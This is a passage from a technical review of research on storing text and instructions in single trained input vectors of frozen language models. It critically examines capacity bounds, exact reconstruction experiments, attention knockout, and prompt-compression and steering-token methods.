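The simple bound assumes that distinguishable values are evenly spaced. The team sets ε to 2⁻¹⁰, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the 16-bit format they consider. But the gaps between 16-bit numbers widen as the numbers grow, reaching 2⁻⁵ between 32 and 64. Even spacing gives each component of Pythia-1B about 134,500 values, more than twice the 65,536 patterns that 16 bits can form. The simple bound for this model, 2,234 tokens, is therefore weaker than the raw storage bound of 2,098 tokens. The simple bound is also the weaker of the two for every other model in the table except Gemma.

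The team also tried spacing that varies with the size of the number. Using this spacing with a separate range for each component raised the bound by 9% to 26%, because it adds many finely spaced values near zero, where few activations lie.

Increasing ε narrows the gap between the bound and the measurement only slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of ε. Making ε a thousand times larger lowers the bound for Pythia-1B only to about 930 tokens. Lowering it to 137 tokens would require each component to have just two distinguishable values. Probably the biggest reason the bound is loose is that it assumes each distinguishable prompt produces a different text, whereas Kuratov and colleagues found many different vectors that produce the same passage.

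The count also assumes that activations can fall anywhere in the cube of side 2r. To measure the space they occupy, the team ran prompts of random tokens through each model and recorded the activation at the last position after the final layer. Giving each component its own range lowered the bound by 3% to 25%, while enclosing the activations in a cone barely changed it.

These measurements don't give a strict proof, because they are of final-layer activations, while the trained vectors enter at the input and can fall outside that range. The mismatch matters little for the simple bound, since doubling r adds one bit to about 17, or 6%. It matters more for the bound with separate ranges, because a component that hardly varies in the last layer may vary widely in a trained vector.

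The last refinement is that the regions differ in size. The team sampled 50 million points from the measured range of final-layer activations and recorded which token the model would rank first at each. In the larger Qwen model, a single token took up 81% of the volume. Most tokens in most models took up well under a millionth. A text with several rare tokens therefore has a much smaller region than an average text, and there may be no prompt that falls within it, even below the simple threshold.

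The team estimated the size of a whole text's region by multiplying the shares of its tokens, then found the length at which the median text's region becomes too small to hold a prompt. This treats the tokens as independent, although the preceding text strongly affects which token comes next. The median text also consists mostly of rare tokens, but it is compared with measurements made on books. The refined ratios of 4.6 to 10.8 are better read as rough estimates than as proven bounds. The simple theorem holds even if the cube is not filled or the regions are unequal, though the true limit is then lower.

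### How many examples a prompt can teach

The same four researchers had used a similar argument a year earlier in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025). They asked how many input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise. The model receives the prompt followed by one of k chosen inputs, each m tokens long, and has to return the matching output vector to within ε.

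This proof replaces finite precision with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the model can amplify a change. If the prompt moves by a distance δ, the output moves by at most L·δ. Prompts that are close enough together therefore count as one. If the prompt has p positions, the number that remain is at most (3Lr/ε)^(d·p), while there are at least (r/3ε)^(d·k·m) clearly different sets of outputs. The second number overtakes the first at

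k = (p/m) · ln(3Lr/ε) / ln(r/3ε)

The width d cancels because the output vectors are as wide as the prompt vectors. The number of pairs can therefore grow at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The number of pairs in a list of worked examples already grows in proportion to the list's length, so a trained prompt can improve on the list by at most a constant factor.

The factor L may be very large. The amplification factors of successive layers multiply, so if each of 32 layers could amplify a change tenfold, L could reach 10³². The bound uses the natural logarithm of L, which would then be about 74, still large enough to make the bound very loose.

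Meyer and colleagues also examine a universality proof that builds a transformer able to memorise any dataset when given the right prompt. They calculate that memorising two pairs of length two this way could require a prompt with more than 10^(10^640) numbers. For single-layer transformers, they prove that no prompt of any length can produce certain combinations of outputs. The reason is similar to the one-head limit that Petrov and colleagues derived.

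### Prompts of any length

The threshold n* grows with the number of vectors, so it does not limit what a model can produce when the prompt can be arbitrarily long. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* builds on the 2025 proof to derive a separate limit for that case.

The derivation uses the fact that attention's output depends only on the proportions of the different vectors in the prompt, if positions are ignored. Repeating the whole prompt once, for example, halves the weight on each copy of a vector and leaves the output the same. A long prompt can therefore be described as a distribution of vectors, with each vector's position attached if order matters.

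The distance between two such distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the vectors of one prompt have to move to turn it into the other. The proof assumes that a model cannot distinguish prompts closer than ε by this measure. The number of distinguishable prompts is then finite even with no limit on length, and most texts become inaccessible beyond

n = (1 + 4r/ε)^d · ln(e + e·(2r/ε)^q) / ln|V|

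where q ≥ 1 determines how the distances are averaged.

This assumption is much stronger than finite precision for each component. If two prompts of 1,000 vectors differ in a single vector by a distance of 50, their average distance is 0.05. The longer the prompt, the less a change to any one vector affects this average, until the change supposedly cannot affect the output. The paper acknowledges that finite precision doesn't imply this and offers an alternative assumption, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens never changes the output. It calls this trivially true for 0.001% of the tokens, which is one token in a prompt of 100,000. But if such a prompt asks the model to repeat a code that appears in it once, deleting one token of the code changes the correct answer.

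A long enough context must dilute the attention on any one position, because attention scores are bounded. But a position whose score exceeds all the others by 20 has e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight of each of them, so it would still receive nearly all of a head's attention among a million tokens.

Even if the assumption holds, the limit is enormous. For the invented model with a width of 2, the formula with q = 1 gives about 500 tokens, compared with three for a single vector. For Pythia-1B, at the precision used earlier, the number of tokens has more than 11,000 digits.

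### The copying experiment

Training long soft prompts takes too much compute, so the team looked for evidence of the any-length limit in a copying task. They fine-tuned pretrained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens. Each model received a string followed by a separator and had to repeat the string. Training stopped when the model copied strings of length 50 without error, or after 10,000 steps. The team then tested it on longer strings that fit in its context window.

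Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. The researchers conclude that the linear growth seen with one to five vectors can't continue forever, and that every transformer has a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

The experiment doesn't isolate that limit. A text is accessible if any prompt produces it, but the copying task tries only the text itself as a prompt. When that prompt fails, another may still work. Kuratov and colleagues made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 trained vectors. The models in the copying task were also trained to copy only strings of up to 50 tokens, so they may have learned a way of copying that fails at longer lengths. And any drop within a context window occurs at lengths far below the theoretical limit for a model like Pythia-1B. The paper leaves an empirical test of the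 any-length theorem to future work.

Training the same models on strings of up to 100 or 200 tokens would help identify the cause of the drop. If it moved to longer strings, the range of training lengths would explain it better than a fixed limit of the architecture.

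## Exact reconstruction and the damage it does

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored when a vector gave at least 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. This doesn't show whether the model can write the text without being given the correct preceding tokens, or how else the vector affects the model. Tarasov and colleagues examined both questions in *Progressive Cramming* (ICML 2026). They trained single input vectors for passages from the same collection of books, then had the models generate text from these vectors by greedy decoding.

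### Two wrong tokens at the start

The first three rows below come from vectors with about 99% teacher-forced accuracy. The last two come from other runs on the largest model. The number of wrong tokens follows from the accuracy.

| Model | Tokens in text | Teacher-forced accuracy | Wrong tokens per text | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 99.04% | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 99.02% | 10.0 | 0.2% |
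| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 99.07% | 14.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 1,568 | 99.72% | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 1,568 | 99.96% | 0.6 | 40.4% |

The position of the errors explains the collapse. In the third row, the model got both the first and the second token wrong in all 50 passages, even under teacher forcing, and the third token in 60% of them. Two errors at the very end of a text would cost greedy decoding only two tokens, but at the start they throw off nearly everything that follows. (The team describes the errors as almost entirely concentrated at the start. In this row, the first three positions account for only 2.6 of the 14.6 errors, but the first error is enough to ruin the text.)

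The model must predict the first token from the vector alone, while later predictions can also use the preceding text. The loss also gives the opening no extra weight, so the first two tokens contribute only two of its 1,568 terms. Tripling the weight of those two tokens cut first-token errors in the largest model from 100% to 28% of passages, but the second token was still wrong in 96%, and greedy accuracy reached only 1.5%. Excluding the marker that opens every text from the loss helped the smallest Llama most, but its greedy accuracy still reached only 3.8%.

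The scores behind the 40.4% average in the last row have a standard deviation of 48.6 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the model must have reproduced about four passages in ten almost completely and the others hardly at all.

### Adding one token at a time

The team's remedy is to lengthen the text gradually and never accept an error:

1. Train the vector until the model ranks the first token of the text first.
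2. Add the next token to the target. Continue training from the vector just found until the model ranks every token so far first.
3. Repeat, with at most 1,000 training steps for each new token and 10,000 for the whole text.
4. When the budget runs out before the latest token fits, keep the last vector that worked.

The table shows the average number of tokens stored this way, with the standard deviation across passages, and the information gain in bits. The last two columns use a variant of the search that the team calls a low-dimensional projection.

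| Model | Tokens | Bits | Tokens, with projection | Bits, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 ± 380 | 4,391 | 1,697 ± 304 | 4,814 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 ± 65 | 1,639 | 500 ± 75 | 1,874 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 ± 61 | 1,208 | 957 ± 143 | 3,271 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 ± 109 | 783 | 697 ± 165 | 2,141 |

The variant writes the vector as e = Wz + b. For most models z has 256 numbers, W is a matrix that turns them into a full-width vector, and b is another full-width vector. For a single text, this changes only how the optimiser moves. The team describes it as restricting e to a space of few dimensions, but training also adjusts W and b, and b alone could reach any vector. The change nearly triples the length for SmolLM2 and more than triples it for Gemma, so the plain search had stopped far short of what one vector can hold.

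The Llama figure also reflects the search's limit on training steps. In a repeat of the plain Llama runs, the average text used 9,981 of its 10,000 steps, so 1,438 tokens is roughly how far the search got before it ran out of steps.

Kuratov and colleagues had found that Pythia-1.4B had a capacity of 160 tokens on books and an average gain of 793 bits. The new search more than doubled both, even though it allowed no errors. The learning rate mattered a lot, as the same procedure stored 188 tokens on ten passages at a rate of 0.01 and 544 at 0.5. At least part of Pythia's apparent weakness in the earlier comparison was therefore due to the search.

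Predictable tokens took few training steps and surprising ones often took many, which supports the earlier finding that capacity depends on how unpredictable a text is. For every token, the team compared the number of steps with the token's cross-entropy without the vector. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, and positive in every passage.

### Why 100% can still fail

If the model ranks every correct token first, greedy decoding should reproduce the text exactly. The paper's main results accordingly list 100% greedy accuracy for these vectors, but an appendix reports that greedy accuracy in ordinary decoding was only 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

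The cause is rounding. Training stops as soon as the correct token's score is ahead, however narrowly, and the exact score depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Teacher forcing processes the whole text at once, while greedy decoding processes a text that grows by one token at a time. The attention software groups its additions differently for different lengths, which is enough to reverse a near tie. When the team kept the length constant during greedy decoding, they recovered most of the lost tokens.

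Another remedy is to continue training until the correct token leads by a fixed margin. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on tokens below it, greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B was 100% accurate, but the average length fell to 700 tokens, or 843 with the projection. With a margin of 0.5 and no extra weight, the length was 1,346 tokens and accuracy was 91%. The team prefers to make decoding match training numerically, which doesn't reduce capacity. For someone who can't control the decoding software, 700 to 850 tokens is more realistic than 1,568 for this model and training budget.

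### A thin path through a wide set of solutions

Training token by token produces a series of vectors, one for each length of text. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For Llama-3.1-8B, it shows that 83 directions account for 99% of the variation among these vectors, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The path doesn't show that all the vectors able to store a text lie in a small region, because it records a single search in which each stage starts from the previous solution. Even a random walk needs few directions by this measure. When the team rearranged the path's step lengths and gave the steps random directions, the resulting walk needed 51 directions for Llama and 41 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose real path needed 33.

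The team ran several searches for the same text from the same starting vector, varying only the learning rate. The resulting vectors had information gains within 1% to 2% of each other, but they lay in very different directions from the starting vector. The average cosine between these directions was 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the model, or angles of 76 to 88 degrees. The set of solutions is therefore wide, and each search path covers only a small part of it. Kuratov and colleagues had found the same kind of scatter when starting from random vectors.

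The team also reports that the solutions were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from the start. This is weaker evidence, because the largest learning rate moved the vector 15 to 43 times as far as the smallest. Even if two solutions lay in the same direction from the start, at distances of 1 and 15 units, they would be 14 units apart, or 1.75 times their average distance from the start.

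A wide set of accurate vectors can still be hard to find. In a plane through the path, the share of vectors with over 90% accuracy fell by a factor of about 100 from the first tokens to the last.

If the solutions for different texts lay in a common subspace, a search could be confined to it, and storing a new text would take far fewer numbers. The team tested this on SmolLM2-1.7B by training one projection (W and b) for 50 passages together, with a separate z of 256 numbers for each passage. The vectors stored 742 tokens on average, not far below the 957 stored when each passage had its own projection. When the team then froze W and b and trained only z for 50 new passages, the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

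The first result is not strong evidence of a shared structure, because any 50 vectors fit in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, and this one had 256. The second result shows that the subspace suited only the passages used to build it. It also counts against the paper's explanation elsewhere that solutions are so common that even a random subspace would contain some. For texts of several hundred tokens, the subspace apparently has to be adjusted to the text.

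### What the vector does to a model that still has the text

A vector that reproduces a text exactly should do no harm when placed in front of that text. The team tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. HellaSwag has short passages with four possible endings, and ARC-Easy has school science questions with four possible answers. For each question, they trained a vector to reproduce the text before the options and placed it in front of that text. They counted the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The scores with a vector include only questions whose vector gave perfect teacher-forced accuracy.

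| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so Llama lost more than half its advantage over guessing on both sets. Reconstruction errors can't explain the drop, because the original text was still there and the model didn't have to generate any of it.

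On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model has to write its answer. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by the question. The team trained vectors on the examples alone or on the whole prompt, and used an untrained random vector as a control.

| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Gemma-3-4B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 28.2% |
| Random | 62.7% | 46.7% | 59.2% | 27.0% |
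| Trained on the examples | 48.1% | 45.9% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Trained on examples and question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |

The random vector did little harm, so an unfamiliar vector alone doesn't explain the zeros. In those three cases, the models produced no readable answer to any of the 512 questions.

How much the zeros prove depends on whether the original prompt still followed the vector, which the paper leaves unclear. If it did, the vector made the model fail even though the model had all the information it needed. If it did not, the model most likely began to recite the worked examples, as it had been trained to do. The random control would then not be a fair comparison, because the model must have been given the question to score 62.7% there.

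The third row avoids this problem, because the question was certainly present. Llama lost 15 points there, but SmolLM2 scored within one point of its result with a random vector. The damage from a trained vector is well established for Llama but varies considerably between models. The team ran no random control on HellaSwag or ARC-Easy. A control vector trained on a different text would have been more informative than a random one, because it could separate the effect of this text's contents from the effect of any vector that makes a model recite.

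### Attention knockout

A vector at the first position can influence a model only through attention, so blocking attention to it layer by layer can show where the damage arises. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, and used it to find the layers at which a model completing a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" picks up information about the company.

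A knockout stops position i from using position j in a given layer by setting the entry Mᵢⱼ of the mask in the attention formula to minus infinity in every head. This reduces the weight to zero, and the other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to one. If a head gave 0.5 of its attention to the vector and 0.3 and 0.2 to two words, knocking out the vector raises the words' weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In the formula that Petrov and colleagues derived for a single head, this knockout sets the vector's share αᵢ to zero.

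Tarasov's team applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

1. Place a trained vector in front of a HellaSwag passage.
2. Choose one or more layers and block all attention to the vector there. Leave every other computation as it is.
3. Measure how many tokens of the passage the model still predicts correctly under teacher forcing, and how often it picks the right ending.
4. Repeat for each layer by itself, then for growing blocks that start at the first layer, then for growing blocks that start at the last.

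Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction but left HellaSwag accuracy the same or slightly higher. The vector received the most attention in late layers, but blocking any one of them changed little. The late layers may still matter, because information can get around a single blocked layer. For that reason, *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockouts to models that control robots, blocks several neighbouring layers at once.

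The growing blocks address this objection. When the team blocked attention to the vector from the first layer upward, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after only the first several layers, even though the later layers could still attend to the vector. When they blocked from the last layer downward, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers. If the late layers did the damage by attending to the vector directly, blocking all of them should have removed it. The vector must therefore do the damage by changing the text's activations in the early layers, which every later layer builds on. The team found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

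So the heavy attention in late layers is a by-product, and it is normal for the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary start-of-text marker receives 71% of attention on average across the layers, while the trained vector receives 38%. The summary of *Progressive Cramming* for general readers nevertheless states that the vector mostly hijacks the model's attention, which doesn't fit the paper's own knockout results.

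The experiment lacks a comparison with a harmless vector. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this sort, repeating its knockout on randomly chosen heads in the same layers to check that the effect is specific. A useful soft prompt also enters at the input and may also have most of its effect in the early layers. If so, the early layers are where any input vector takes effect, and finding the damage there is little evidence of what kind of code the vector contains.

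### Capacity by depth

The early layers take in the vector, but a model might need many more layers to turn it into text. To test this, the team cut five models down to their first 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers. They repaired each cut model with brief training on web text, then stored book passages in it token by token. The table gives the average number of tokens stored, and its first column includes each model's full number of layers.

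| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (24) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B (36) | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | not run |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 97 | 184 | 400 | not run | 1,438 |

The paper concludes that capacity rises steadily with both depth and model size. Capacity does rise in every model between one and eight layers, but SmolLM2 stores 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. Capacity doesn't consistently rise with model size either. SmolLM2 is the smallest of the five models, yet it stores the most with two or four layers and is second only to Qwen3-8B with eight. The paper's claim that the larger model always stores more at equal depth is accompanied by a ranking of only the two Qwen models and SmolLM3.

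A different way of cutting SmolLM2 also breaks the trend. When the team kept equal numbers of layers from the beginning and the end, the repaired models stored 234 tokens with 2 layers, 453 with 4, 429 with 8 and 335 with 16.

The repair may explain part of this, since the team retrained the cut models but not the full ones. The search also affects the result. The full SmolLM2's 335 tokens underestimate its capacity, because it stored 455 to 500 at a higher learning rate, as many as the eight-layer version or more, and 957 with the projection. Among three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers each, capacity rose from 42 tokens at a width of 576 to 85 at 960 and 429 at 2,048. Wider models seem to hold more, although these three also differ in their original training.

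Supplying vectors at every layer instead of only at the input raised the limit much further. Llama-3.2-1B stored 402 tokens in one input vector and 4,096 with prefix tuning, which by the team's count trains 16 times as many numbers in this 16-layer model. Prefix tuning therefore stored about 256 tokens per trained vector, fewer than the single input vector did.

### Is anything in the vector usable?

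*Progressive Cramming* concludes that exact reconstruction can come from brittle steering, which triggers the right sequence of tokens without giving the model information it can use for anything else. The paper's conference slides make the stronger claim that the vector stores "nothing the model can use".

An experiment with partly random models supports the milder version well. When the team replaced all the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones but kept its trained embeddings, a single vector still made the model reproduce 148 tokens, 44% of the normal figure. Random layers have learned nothing about English, so a vector can make a model reproduce a text exactly even if the model doesn't understand it. Replacing the output matrix did far more damage, leaving only 34 tokens.

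The tests don't establish the stronger version. A drop in HellaSwag accuracy shows that a vector interferes with the model, but the vector could still carry usable information. The closest to a direct test removed the text and gave SmolLM2 only the vector. The model then scored 34.6% on HellaSwag and 30.9% on ARC-Easy, not far above guessing. Without scores for the model given neither text nor vector, we can't tell whether even that small advantage came from the vector.

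A model can also use the vector indirectly, by writing out the text and then reading what it has written. The team stored the 32-token openings of 16 passages, each in its own vector, and let SmolLM2 generate 64 tokens from each vector. Another language model judged 15 of the 16 openings adequately restored, 8 of the continuations coherent and 10 relevant. When the team also trained the vectors to keep the activations close to their normal values, the judging model rated 10 continuations coherent and 12 relevant. With so few passages the improvement could be chance, but it suggests that some of the damage comes from the training objective and is not inevitable when a text is stored in one vector.

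*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* supports the same conclusion for the two vectors used in one-pass generation. Among vectors trained for paraphrases of the same text, the repeated vector m tended to cluster by meaning, but the first vector e did so only weakly. Forcing e to resemble an ordinary sentence embedding ruined reconstruction. The model still reproduced texts accurately, though, when training only made the similarities among different texts' e vectors match those among their sentence embeddings. Most of the evidence for clustering is two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate it, and none of it shows that a frozen model can use the added structure.

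*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. It still writes a text into a few vectors by minimising reconstruction loss, but it also trains the model to answer queries from those vectors. Researchers can also keep the model frozen and change the objective from reproducing a text to preserving its effect, as they do when they replace an instruction with a single vector.

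## Replacing an instruction with one vector

A vector can replace an instruction without reproducing its wording, as long as it makes the model respond as if the instruction were in the prompt. One way to get such a vector is to train a soft prompt until the model's outputs match those it gives with the instruction. The survey *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2024) notes the drawback that every new instruction needs its own training run. Trained compressors avoid this by computing the vectors for any text in one pass.

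### Trained compressors

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, fine-tuned a whole language model to compress its instructions. They put one or more tokens, called gist tokens, between the instruction and the user's input. They also changed the attention mask so that nothing after the gist tokens could attend to the instruction, so the instruction could affect the response only through the gist tokens.

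One gist token did about as well as ten, even for instructions that averaged 26 tokens. ChatGPT compared the responses with those of a model fine-tuned without the mask, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. LLaMA-7B won 49.7% of comparisons on new instructions similar to its training data and 45.8% on instructions written by people. A model that never received the instruction won 25.4% and 22.2%, respectively. Compression sometimes lost exact details. When an instruction listed the allowed categories for a news title, one model given the compressed instruction answered "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

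Like a prefix position, a gist token supplies keys and values in every layer, so in LLaMA-7B it holds 64 times as many numbers as a soft-prompt vector. Servers can already store an instruction's keys and values for reuse. Compared with doing that, using one gist token was only 1% faster, but it took a 26th of the memory.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained an encoder to turn 512 tokens of text into 128 vectors, which a frozen language model receives as input embeddings. The encoder is a copy of that model adjusted with LoRA. They trained it first to make the frozen model reproduce and continue texts, and then to make it answer questions about them. GPT-4 compared the answers that a Llama 2 chat model gave from the vectors with those it gave from the full text. The answers from the vectors won 20% of the comparisons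 and lost 45%. With 256 vectors, wins and losses were equal.

Training an encoder to reproduce the text may be part of the problem. *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) points out that this trains the encoder to preserve every token, regardless of importance.

*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) used a similar encoder but passed on the keys and values at every layer, as in prefix tuning. It compressed texts of up to about 500 tokens into 16, 4 or 1 positions. Averaged over five sets of questions, the frozen model kept 73%, 67% and 62% of the score it reached with the full text. Ge and colleagues' method kept only 41% with one position. Li and colleagues report no score for a model given only the question, so it is unclear how much of the 62% came from the compressed text.

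### A weighted sum of activations

All three compressors need extensive training. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, compress an instruction into one activation with a small network and leave the language model frozen. Their main experiments use the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Run the instruction through the first 12 of the model's 32 layers, and keep the activation hᵢ at each token i.
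2. Feed each activation separately into the small network M, which returns a single number, the weight of that token.
3. Multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.
4. Give the model a second prompt that contains a placeholder token and the user's input, but no instruction. At layer 2, replace the placeholder's activation with the sum.
5. Let the model answer.

The injected vector is therefore

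v = Σᵢ M(hᵢ) hᵢ

This resembles an attention head, except that the weights don't have to be positive or sum to one. Training adjusts only M to raise the probability of the correct answer. For example, if the instruction asks for a country's capital and the input is "Italy", the correct answer is "Rome".

Ardoin and colleagues trained M on eight such tasks, including capitals, currencies, antonyms and translation from English to French. Each task had ten wordings for training and ten others for testing. They used three more tasks only for testing: translation from French to English, chemical symbols, and addition. For comparison, they also trained a small transformer that reads all the activations together and outputs the vector directly. In the masked prompt, the placeholder stays unchanged and the model receives no instruction in any form.

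| Accuracy | Masked prompt | Transformer compressor | Weighted sum | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 32.6% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 85.8% |
| Held-out prompts, same tasks | 34.0% | 70.6% | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| New tasks | 18.5% | 43.9% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

On held-out prompts, the weighted sum closed 97% of the gap between the masked prompt and the full prompt. On new tasks, it closed 58%.

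The first figure probably understates what compression loses. Training rewarded correct answers, so it could also have taught the model the expected answer format, and on the training prompts the vector did better than the instruction it replaced. The scoring is also lenient in every column, because an answer counts as correct if the target appears anywhere in the output, ignoring capitals. A model that repeats "Hydrogen" is therefore marked correct when the target is the symbol "H".

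These tasks also require little information from the vector, since picking one of eight known tasks takes only three bits. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is a harder test because each question is different. Ardoin and colleagues compressed the question into the vector and gave the model only the four possible answers as text. The weighted sum reached 77% accuracy on test questions and the transformer compressor 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. The vector could reach 77% without containing the whole question, because the topic is often enough to rule out some of the options, and the activations may already include a guess at the answer by layer 12.

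### Which layers and which tokens

Ardoin and colleagues chose the two layers by training the weighting network for one pass through the data with each of many pairs. It did best when they read the activations in the middle of the model and injected the sum near the beginning. A coarse search led them to read at layer 10 and inject at layer 4, and a finer one led to layers 12 and 2.

By the middle layers, each activation has already gathered information from earlier tokens. Injecting the activation early leaves 30 layers in which later positions can use that information. The information from layer 12 also passes through layers 3 to 12 a second time, which never happens in normal use. The method still works, which suggests that early and middle layers encode information in partly compatible ways.

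The largest learned weight usually falls on a word that defines the task. Across 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry, it fell on "industry", "field" or "sector" in 85% and on the final punctuation mark, where the model can gather information from the whole sentence, in another 10%.

A few well-chosen tokens can be enough even without a trained network. For one instruction about capital cities, Ardoin and colleagues set the weights by hand in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Extra weight on "capital", "city" and the final colon gave 80.2% accuracy, and adding weights that rose steadily with position raised it to 85.1%. They scaled the vector to a length of 100,000, large enough that later layers probably couldn't change its direction much. But hand-set weights are fragile, since the same recipe scored only about 6% on the chat version.

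### Why the simpler compressor generalises better

The weighted sum is more limited in what it can produce than the transformer compressor, but its network, with about 11 million trainable parameters, may be larger. The paper gives the compressor's width as 64 in the main text and 512 in an appendix. At a width of 64, the compressor would have far fewer trainable parameters than the weighting network.

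For an instruction of ten tokens, however, the weighting network controls only ten numbers. The rest of the vector comes from the frozen model's activations. These already represent the task, even when the instruction is new, so the network only has to identify which tokens matter. That ability can transfer between tasks.

The transformer compressor can output vectors unrelated to the instruction's activations. During training it could learn one good vector for each of the eight tasks, much like eight soft prompts, and learn to choose among them. This would work well on familiar prompts but provide no vector for a ninth task. If the compressor's width is 64, its outputs probably also lie in a space of about 64 dimensions fitted to the training tasks. Such a space can transfer badly, as Tarasov and colleagues found with their shared projection.

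The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because Ardoin and colleagues used mean centring (normally, subtracting the average activation) only with the weighted sum. A fairer test would use mean centring with both methods or with neither. It would also include a transformer that reads the whole instruction but outputs only weights. If that transformer generalised well, the restriction on the output would be the likely reason.

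### Nine tasks in one vector

In a separate experiment, Ardoin and colleagues dropped the compressor and trained the injected vector directly, as one trains a soft prompt. They used a single vector for several tasks and gave the task number in the input, as in "Task 3: Italy". They found no measurable loss of accuracy in either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.2-1B as they increased the number of tasks to nine.

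Encoding nine tasks in one vector takes little information if the model can already perform them, because the vector only has to link each number to a task. There are about 20 million ways to assign nine of the paper's eleven tasks to the numbers 1 to 9, so specifying one assignment takes about 24 bits. Picking out the tasks would take more bits if the model can do many others, but one optimised vector can hold thousands. Some tasks can also be guessed from the input. "Mona Lisa" suggests the artist whatever the number, while "Italy" could call for a capital, a currency, a continent or a country code.

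The result therefore gives little evidence about the maximum number of tasks. It shows that several instructions can share one vector when training optimises them together, and that the frozen model can select the relevant one.

### Does width explain the weaker small models?

On ARC-Easy, the weighted sum did worse in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3.5-4B than in two models with 8 billion weights. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' narrower activations limit compression. They list widths of 1,024 for Llama-3.2-1B, 2,560 for Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 for both larger models.

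The first of these figures, a width of 1,024 for Llama-3.2-1B, is wrong. Configuration files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, give a width of 2,048 for both the chat version and a copy of the base version. They also list 32 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, which multiply to 2,048. The smallest model is therefore half as wide as the largest, not a quarter as wide. The specification site ApX also gives 1,024, so the mistake is not confined to one paper.

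Width could matter because vectors that are added together may interfere more in a narrower model. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.022 at 2,048. If activations behaved like random directions, they would interfere with one another about 1.4 times as much in the narrower model. That difference is modest, and real activations are not random.

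Lack of room in the vector probably isn't the explanation. A 25-token question at 5 bits per token contains 125 bits, far below the 2,120 that Kuratov and colleagues measured for one vector in Llama-3.2-1B. The nine-task vector also worked in that model. The narrower models also have fewer weights, and may be worse at building a useful summary in their middle layers or at using one in an unfamiliar form. Results from four models aren't enough to separate these causes. Restricting the injected vector to 2,048 dimensions inside the 8-billion-weight Llama would test width while keeping everything else the same.

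### One input vector per behaviour

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train a separate vector for each instruction and then combine the vectors. Each vector, which they call a steering token, is a soft prompt of length one that follows the user's prompt. They train 15 steering tokens for requirements that a program can check: the answer's language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences.

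The training method is self-distillation, in which the same frozen model plays two roles. As the teacher, it receives the prompt x and a written instruction I, such as "Answer in French". As the student, it receives the prompt and the trainable vector e. Training changes e to minimise

T² · KL(P_teacher(y | x, I), P_student(y | x, e))

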